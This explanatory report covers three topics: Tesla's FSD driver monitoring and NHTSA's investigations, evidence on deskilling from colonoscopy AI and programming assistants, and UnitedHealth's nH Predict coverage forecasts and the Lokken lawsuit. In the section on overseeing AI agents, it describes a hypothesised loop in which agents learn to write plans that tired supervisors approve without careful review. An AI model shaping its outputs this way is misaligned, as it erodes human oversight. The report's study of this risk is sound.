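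Tesla's function that recommends FSD to drowsy drivers prompted a letter from Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation. FSD requires the driver to supervise continuously, but the function encourages its use when the driver may be too tired to do so. Topka noted that Tesla's manuals told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, and she asked whether the company stood by those instructions.

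*Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that in December 2025 an X user asked whether texting was now possible with version 14.2.1, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, and the Model Y manual told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot. Although Musk's reply did not change the software, drivers may well give more weight to the chief executive than to a manual. Five months later, version 14.3.3 reduced driver monitoring alerts, and Musk presented this as an improvement, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD Now Nags Less, And That Has Safety Critics Worried*.

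According to the release note reposted by eastexsteve (2026) in *Tesla's latest software update is a biggie*, the September update lets the car activate FSD during manual driving if a frontal crash is imminent and braking may not be enough, or if the driver is not sufficiently attentive, for example while reaching towards the back seat. Bishop (2026) stresses in *Tesla’s FSD can now grab the wheel* that this applies even to people who have never turned FSD on. For the next few seconds, FSD with an inattentive driver is very likely safer than an inattentive driver alone. But according to the release note, FSD will "then continue driving", so a driver's inattention can start a system that needs the driver's supervision. Slowing down and handing control back would give much of the same protection without that problem.

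Jadhav (2026), in *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD*, reports that the identity check could block everyone except approved drivers from using FSD and alert the owner's phone. This would help prevent unauthorized use, but an approved driver could still look away from the road.

### From lane keeping to whole routes

Basic Autopilot decides how to hold a lane and how fast to follow the car ahead, but the driver still has to decide whether to stop at a red light. FSD makes that decision too, along with turns, lane changes and the other choices on a route. NHTSA's records up to August 2022 include 15 crashes involving the beta version of FSD, so it was on public roads by then. Tesla has since described FSD as "effectively point-to-point autonomous transport in your own car".

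A system that makes more driving decisions can make new kinds of errors. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million vehicles after connecting FSD to 58 incidents, including cars that ran red lights or crossed into oncoming lanes. Electrek (2026) reports that the count had reached 80 by December, with most of the reports coming from drivers' complaints, and that Tesla repeatedly got more time to supply data.

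On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over in the ordinary way. That day NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards, some of which may have been judged inapplicable (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In Tesla's cars that still have a wheel, drivers supervise more kinds of decision than they did in 2015, but recent software versions require less of their attention.

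### The investigation behind the 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. It excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off Autosteer. Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

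NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the best evidence on driver attention. Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible before impact in 109 of the frontal crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it had been visible for at least ten. Among 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

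These records contain only crashes, and inattentive people also crash ordinary cars, so the records cannot show whether Autopilot made crashes more frequent. But the drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria and still failed to react, so those criteria were a poor measure of whether someone was watching the road.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an industry outlier, with weak checks on the driver and a permissive system. If a driver nudged the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically. Tesla's design discouraged the small corrections that keep a person involved. It also contributed to the 111 unintended switch-offs, after which cruise control kept the car moving while nobody steered.

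### Whether the remedy worked

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, covering about two million cars, and delivered the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes its five parts:

- an optional way to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, which also makes an accidental steering override switch off cruise control;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways;
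- closer monitoring just after the driver engages Autopilot;
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available;
- larger and higher alerts on the screen of the Model 3 and Model Y.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy was enough (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had found 20 crashes of the same three types in cars with the new software. With the cabin camera covered, its test centre found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The single-pull option, meant to address the confusion behind the 111 switch-offs, was off by default in existing cars, and drivers could reverse it even while moving. Carnegie Mellon automated driving safety researcher Phil Koopman said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that "Tesla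 tried to do the least possible remedy".

A preliminary count found 20 crashes in about four months among cars that had installed the recall update. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The later number is lower, so it does not prove that the recall achieved nothing, but it excludes cars that had not yet installed the update. A fair comparison needs the miles driven with and without the remedy, which NHTSA requested from Tesla. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024), Tesla's first reply was entirely confidential. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

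NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as remedied, nearly 99%. A car counts as remedied once it has the update, even if its owner never found the single-pull setting.

### FSD in fog, dust and glare

Even an attentive driver may not know that poor visibility has impaired the car's cameras. FSD has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and Tesla added software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA began examining that software in October 2024. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes a possible recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

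NHTSA's case is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, and FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) reported that the agency was looking at six more. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the poor conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Even a careful driver would have no time to act on an alert that late.

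The 2024 change to FSD's alert for degraded performance matters because a yellow message without a sound is easier to miss than a red one with a chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the reasons for that change and any tests behind it, and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA also listed 15 public statements, including Musk's answer on texting and a video he shared of a driver making espresso, and asked whether each implied more automation than FSD has. It requested a list of every acceptable hand position and every activity allowed while FSD drives. The fact that NHTSA still had to ask this in 2026 suggests that the driver's duties had become unclear.

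Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August, but the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on software changes and on Tesla's strategy for keeping drivers engaged. No recall decision appears to have followed by early December.

### Recalls and overnight updates

The recall process suits a faulty part, which doesn't change during the months investigators can take to identify the defect and stays fixed once a mechanic replaces it. Software delivered over the air can change during the investigation and again after the remedy. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Faces More Questions From Feds on Autopilot Safety* described this difficulty in August 2023, after NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain an update that let some drivers keep their hands off the wheel for longer. The agency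 had learned that the feature was already in customers' cars and was worried that more people would try to activate it.

Tesla can change its driver monitoring much faster than NHTSA can investigate and secure a recall. The recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation. At the monthly pace Musk described in 2025, Tesla could relax its monitoring about 28 times in such a period. Within five months of the recall, Tesla had altered one of the remedy's checks, the closer monitoring after Autopilot is engaged. It had also released updates outside the recall that were aimed at related crash types, without declaring them a remedy for a defect.

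The visibility case shows how hard it can be to establish which software cars are running. Tesla began developing an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said in April 2025 that new camera processing had eliminated the glare problem, but almost a year later NHTSA did not know which cars had received it, or when.

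Over-the-air updates delivered the 2023 remedy to nearly every affected car without a workshop visit. They also helped resolve problems with Tesla's remote parking feature, which had been involved in about 100 minor crashes without injuries. NHTSA closed its investigation of the feature in April 2026, partly because updates had addressed the causes. But a later update can weaken a safeguard as quickly as an earlier one repaired it, so counting updated cars at a single moment doesn't show whether the safeguard remains in place.

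NHTSA has begun to adapt its questions. In July it asked Tesla to list every relevant change, including those planned for the next 120 days, with the reason for each, its measured effect on crashes, and whether Tesla would file a recall for it. This comes closer to continuous supervision, but it depends on Tesla answering on time. European regulators can examine a system before it goes on sale, which gives them more leverage at that stage, and European law also has criteria for when a changed product needs a new assessment. Companies can still resist the initial review. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that Tesla pressed the Dutch vehicle authority to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000.

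### Tesla's safety figures

Jake Fisher, who leads car testing at Consumer Reports, said in 2023 that cameras are better than steering-wheel sensors at ensuring attention. Monitoring can therefore improve even with fewer reminders to touch the wheel, if the camera works and the software treats a long look away as a problem. Drivers also describe crashes that FSD prevented, in one case by reacting to a car running a stop sign before the driver could see it. Such accounts are credible, but people have less reason to post about times they had to intervene.

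Tesla's main evidence for safety is crash statistics. According to EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*, Tesla reported during the 2023 recall that its drivers had one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the fourth quarter of 2022, and one per 1.4 million without it. Autopilot miles are probably easier on average because people tend to use it on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. More recently, Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car on FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk showed a chart with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes.

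In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged these claims in a letter to NHTSA that drew on a Reuters investigation (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Their most serious objection is that Tesla counted its own crashes with airbag deployment and compared them with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a larger group that includes many milder crashes. If, hypothetically, half of the towed crashes set off an airbag, the mismatch alone would make Tesla's cars look twice as safe as they are relative to other cars. Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and lacks many modern safety features.

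The senators' objection to Tesla's time window is probably less important. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. In NHTSA's earlier study of Autopilot, 43 of 55 crashes after an accidental override happened within five seconds, so a five-second window would have included most of them. FSD may differ, but the shorter window alone is unlikely to create a tenfold advantage.

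Missing data are harder to assess. Tesla learns of crashes mainly through the car's data connection, which a severe impact can destroy, and mostly when an airbag or similar device has deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Outsiders cannot easily supply the missing data, because federal crash reports do not include miles driven and Tesla routinely redacts details from the reports it files. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, encountered such redactions in November. FSD may well be safer than average driving, but the published figures cannot establish by how much.

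Even better figures would not show what happens once supervision weakens, because they measure FSD together with a driver who was supposed to be watching and who sometimes prevented the crash. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would look closely at its safety statistics before allowing drivers to text. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that allowing texting would mean that "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". Reliance on supervision is also a problem for Musk's promotion of FSD for older people. Osmonbekov (2026) observes in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that those who need it most may be least able to supervise it.

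A more useful test would compare crashes per mile before and after each loosening of driver monitoring, on the same hardware and similar roads. Tesla should have much of the data for this. In its July request, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode since July 2024, a period that covers the changes in versions 13.2.9 and 14.3.3.

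## Colonoscopy with AI and the loss of skill needed to take over

When a machine does a task for long enough, people may lose the ability to do it themselves, which researchers call deskilling. They may then notice that the machine has failed but be unable to take over. A Tesla driver who has stopped watching the road, by contrast, still knows how to drive. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which human oversight can reduce harm, and taking over from a failing system is the least demanding of them.

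Much of the medical evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the video, and the doctor decides what to do about them. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

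### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the date of an examination determined whether it had AI. This let the researchers compare the same doctors' unaided work in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

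The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

| Period and method | Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That range runs from a small change to one in which doctors would find adenomas in over a third fewer patients than before. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

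The confidence interval only accounts for chance. The study had no comparison group of doctors working without AI over the same months, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes between autumn and winter. One large change was Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), argued that this jump in workload could explain the fall. People from a waiting list may also differ from earlier patients in ways the statistical adjustment missed, especially as the reason for the examination was not recorded in 37% of cases.

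The rate fell at all four centres, so a problem at one clinic is an unlikely explanation, but a national change in who got an appointment would affect every centre. The rate fell most steeply at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one.

The examinations with AI don't settle the matter either. In an earlier randomised trial, this software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, so that 22.4% was their normal unaided rate, AI should have raised it to about 27%, not far from the 25.3% observed. But the same figures could arise if doctors had lost some skill and the software made up for part of the loss.

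The journal published letters about the study in December 2025. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

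Even if AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when it was on. A habit of waiting for the software's marker could carry over to days without the software, but people can probably drop a habit faster than they can relearn a lost skill.

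### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after AI is permanently removed. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while using it and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. That final figure did not differ significantly from the starting level once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

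For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies below this interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in this group, although the two studies measured different things. A smaller loss remains possible, since the bottom of the interval corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%. The evidence for the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

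Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' unaided detection over three years at a single centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matched so that patients examined with and without AI were similar. When working unaided, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a modest loss of skill. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026),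 the team urges caution and notes that the existing studies differ too much for definitive conclusions.

One small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found a gain. Among six endoscopists, those who had trained with AI later had better quality measures when working independently. With so few participants, differences in talent could easily produce this result. Together, the studies make a temporary drop in unaided performance plausible, but the evidence for a lasting loss is weak.

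### Programmers who learn with AI

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern whether people keep a skill they already have, while research on programmers examines whether people acquire the skill at all, which will affect who can take over in ten years.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and one group could use a chat assistant capable of writing the full solution. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower, which the paper reports as a 17% difference. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test how well people find and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the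 group without AI learned this skill by running into more errors and fixing them alone.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all the code finished fastest and averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the second group may just have been more eager to learn. Participants also had instructions to work as fast as possible, which encourages delegation, and they took the quiz straight afterwards, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later.

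Studies of students have found less harm. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 learners. It found no clear loss on average in studies that barred AI from the exam, where students who had learned with AI scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than students who had learned without it (confidence interval from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher). In studies that allowed AI in the exam, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. Someone who saw only the results of exams taken with AI could easily mistake the tool's contribution for learning.

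Shen and Tamkin's study came out after the search for this meta-analysis had ended, and its gap of 0.74 is far larger than the average. Much of the difference may come from comparing a single hour of work under time pressure with a course lasting weeks. The effect also seems to depend on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces and linked signs of AI replacing practice to slower skill growth, except among users on the rosters of two elite contests. These users chose how to work, so the slower learners may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

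### How the fallback fades

A hospital that adopts detection software can in principle switch it off, because its doctors used to work without it. The long window, the months or years in which people can still withdraw a system without unacceptable losses, depends on whether those doctors can still work unaided.

If AI caused the whole of the Polish decline, switching it off would leave a centre's detection rate at 22.4%, at least for a while, rather than returning it to 28.4%. A manager who compared days with and without AI that winter would see a benefit of 2.9 points and a good reason to keep the software, but a comparison with the previous autumn would show that detection was 3.1 points lower even with AI. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same problem for randomised trials, where doctors in the unaided group may already be used to AI, which would make the software look better than it is.

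Under these conditions, the AI becomes harder to withdraw even if nobody decides to make it permanent. Hospital policy can still name unaided examination as the fallback while fewer staff can do it well. Rebuilding the skill also takes longer once experienced doctors retire. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach adequate detection. Their own trial is encouraging, since detection held up after the clinics removed the software. But all of those doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the result provides little evidence about doctors who have only ever worked with AI.

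### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) extends this concern to the supervision of AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Supervising an agent takes expertise, attention and independent judgement, but people who hand work to agents get less practice in all of these.

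Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired supervisors approve plans that sound fluent and confident. If developers treat those approvals as successes and train on them, agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer. They present this as a risk, not as something researchers have observed in a deployed agent.

The slogan combines two problems that call for different remedies. Attention that drops during a long session, as it seemed to among Anthropic's testers, can recover after a break, but a skill that has faded over months needs practice. The slogan is also too general, given the results from Norway and Japan. How much of the task the person still does probably matters most. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and looks at the bowel wall, but a developer supervising an agent may write no code at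 all. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning with agents than with their chat assistant for a similar reason. Their prediction seems likely to hold in practice, but much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite on coding agents consists of self-reports and early studies.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, often faster than anyone can follow. This difference will make adapting harder, but people may still adapt.

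### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, drawing on earlier research into automation:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about decisions that need human judgement, or presents related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors reveal whether overseers still catch mistakes |
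| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI and practise judging its output |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts, and rotation between aided and unaided work |
| Role design | Overseers have the right expertise and gain nothing from approving |

Most of these measures protect attention. Regular unaided work is the main one that preserves skill, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for hospitals too, but the colonoscopy studies give it little support. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, probably far more than any hospital would schedule as practice, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, unaided work alone did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI and showed no decline, but without a comparison group that always used AI, nobody can tell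 whether the unaided work was the reason.

Doctors may need feedback to maintain their skill, because one who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually never finds out. Running the software on a recording afterwards and showing the doctor what it would have marked could make routine work useful as practice, though this too would need a trial.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This is easier to justify because it would reveal a decline whatever the cause, and many centres already record detection rates. It works better for a whole centre than for one doctor. If a doctor's true detection rate is 25%, chance alone can move the result from 100 unaided examinations by about eight points in either direction. The examinations with and without AI also have to be comparable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*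 (2026) reports that 181 university students scored much higher on assignments with AI than in supervised exams without it, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing.

If AI helps to find adenomas, some patients get a less thorough examination when their doctors practise without it. Simulators avoid this, and they can present failures too rare to practise on in ordinary work. Van de Sande and colleagues include simulation in their proposal, but neither they nor Mitchell and colleagues test it. The aviation research that Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite in their reply concerns pilots losing manual flying skills under heavy automation. It supports the need for a remedy but doesn't show that simulators provide one. A useful trial would randomly assign doctors who use AI to simulator sessions, unaided days with feedback or no extra practice, and compare how well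 they detect adenomas without AI a year later.

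## UnitedHealth's nursing-home forecast and the step from advice to decision

nH Predict is a program that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such stays for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the part of the US public health programme for older and disabled people in which private companies provide the coverage. It began this work for UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, in July 2019. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020 and, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024.

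Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the program in a 2023 series, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Former employees told them that managers had turned the forecast into a deadline, which UnitedHealth denies. The naviHealth staff were experienced clinicians who often thought a patient needed a longer stay, but they said they risked their jobs by acting on that judgment. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies, by contrast, may have lost some of the skill they needed to correct their software.

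### What the program calculates

A naviHealth employee, called a case manager or care coordinator, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimates the patient's recovery, hours of therapy, length of stay and discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

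Several of the former employees found this useful. UnitedHealth Group explains in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that a likely discharge date helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment in time. Most patients would rather be at home, and nursing homes have a history of keeping people longer than necessary because Medicare paid for it.

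A typical stay makes a poor limit for an individual. If half of similar patients stayed longer than 17 days, a rule that ended payment on day 17 would cut off that half, including the sickest. The database also records how long people stayed, which is not always how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some patients leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If naviHealth adds stays to the database that its own denials shortened, later forecasts will be shorter too. The company has not published a study of the program's accuracy.

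### The 3% and 1% targets

naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast number of days in 2022, and narrowed it to less than 1% for 2023, according to internal documents obtained by STAT. The target applied to the total for a case manager's patients, so one patient could stay longer if another left early. If the program forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them under the 2023 target.

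The change may have been smaller than it looks. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, but the 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth left them out in 2022, including them in 2023 would have lowered the average and given case managers more room for long stays.

Even so, a 1% margin is very small. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told a Senate investigation about a patient whose forecast was 13.2 days but who had been prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. The insurer did not cover those 16 days. Covering them would have used up the whole 1% margin on 1,600 forecast days, or about 94 stays of 17 days each.

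A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said her supervisors held her personally to 3% and then to 1%. The documents support her on this point. One case manager's goals for the year included the target, and a staff presentation tracked case managers against it monthly. The documents don't show how often anyone was punished for missing it. naviHealth fired Lynch in 2023 for missing several goals, including this one and paperwork deadlines.

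### How a forecast comes to settle a decision

The forecast first becomes the expected discharge date. UnitedHealth acknowledges in its filing that care coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, although the coordinator has the final say over the schedule. Payment can end at one of these reviews. According to STAT, naviHealth told staff to time reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day forecast, and to mention that date at their first meeting with the patient.

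Case managers must justify extending a patient's stay past the forecast. Former employees said that supervisors questioned attempts to extend a stay, and that an employee who made several might be told to retrain. When a patient's appeal added days, managers wanted to know what had gone wrong. Justifying a longer stay also takes time that case managers may not have. One was responsible for 27 patients, and for as many as 40 in a recent week.

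The target applies to the total of these departures. A case manager may have a good medical reason for each extension and still finish the year with a bad score, because the score doesn't distinguish a patient who stayed too long from one whose forecast was too short.

Formally, people still make the decision. Under UnitedHealth's rules, a care coordinator can approve further care, but only a physician, called a medical director, can refuse it. This is a real safeguard, because neither the program nor a coordinator can end coverage alone. However, coordinators hold much of the power to approve, and their targets discourage approval. If a coordinator does not approve care, the case goes to a medical director, who may know the patient only from the file. UnitedHealth employs about 122 medical directors for some 2,000 coordinators, or about one for every 16.

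In 2021, employees complained that a physician kept overruling their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

If the former employees are right, the forecast in effect decided when coverage ended unless someone was willing to resist it. Management would then have expanded the program's decision scope without changing its code. Automation bias can also make people defer to a forecast, but a target puts pressure even on staff who distrust the forecast to follow it. The European Union's highest court has similarly ruled that a score can itself be a decision if others rely on it heavily enough.

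A case from before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 complicates the former employees' view that things changed after the purchase. In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was insured by Security Health Plan, which also used naviHealth. The program forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast when asserting that she no longer qualified. UnitedHealth now states that medical directors make these decisions without relying on nH Predict. Citing the forecast doesn't prove that the director relied on it, but the Walter record shows that the forecast could enter a physician's reasoning before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth or set any of the reported targets.

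### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a UnitedHealthcare member from Wisconsin, went into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. According to his estate, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing care after about 19 days. In November 2023 his family and others filed a class action alleging that the company used the nH Predict program in place of physicians. The patients' lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) that the program's "recommendations" dictated coverage in practice, because the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from them.

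UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a planning aid and that only physicians deny coverage, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient. It also says that since May 2023, coordinators have not used the program when approving care in advance. Most of the dispute is about the program's use during stays, which that claim does not cover.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how insurers make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare's policy documents had promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions, and the court can check whether the company kept that promise without ruling on Medicare policy. The case therefore depends on who made the coverage decisions,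 and a court could find that the company broke its promise without finding that any particular patient needed more care.

The next large dispute was over what evidence UnitedHealth had to produce. In its *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota told the company to hand over records on the purpose of nH Predict and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement. UnitedHealth must also produce evaluations and disciplinary records for the relevant coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017, along with documents from its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to hand over the program's source code or data. The order leaves the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage to a later stage.

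The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Riebel and colleagues give the figures as 8.7% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase can't be attributed to the program alone, because naviHealth also brought in its own staff and review procedures. It also manages care in rehabilitation hospitals, where the court accepted that UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict. A fair test would compare denial rates in nursing homes with those in settings where naviHealth worked without the program.

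The case has not reached trial. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may move because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose later deadlines, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

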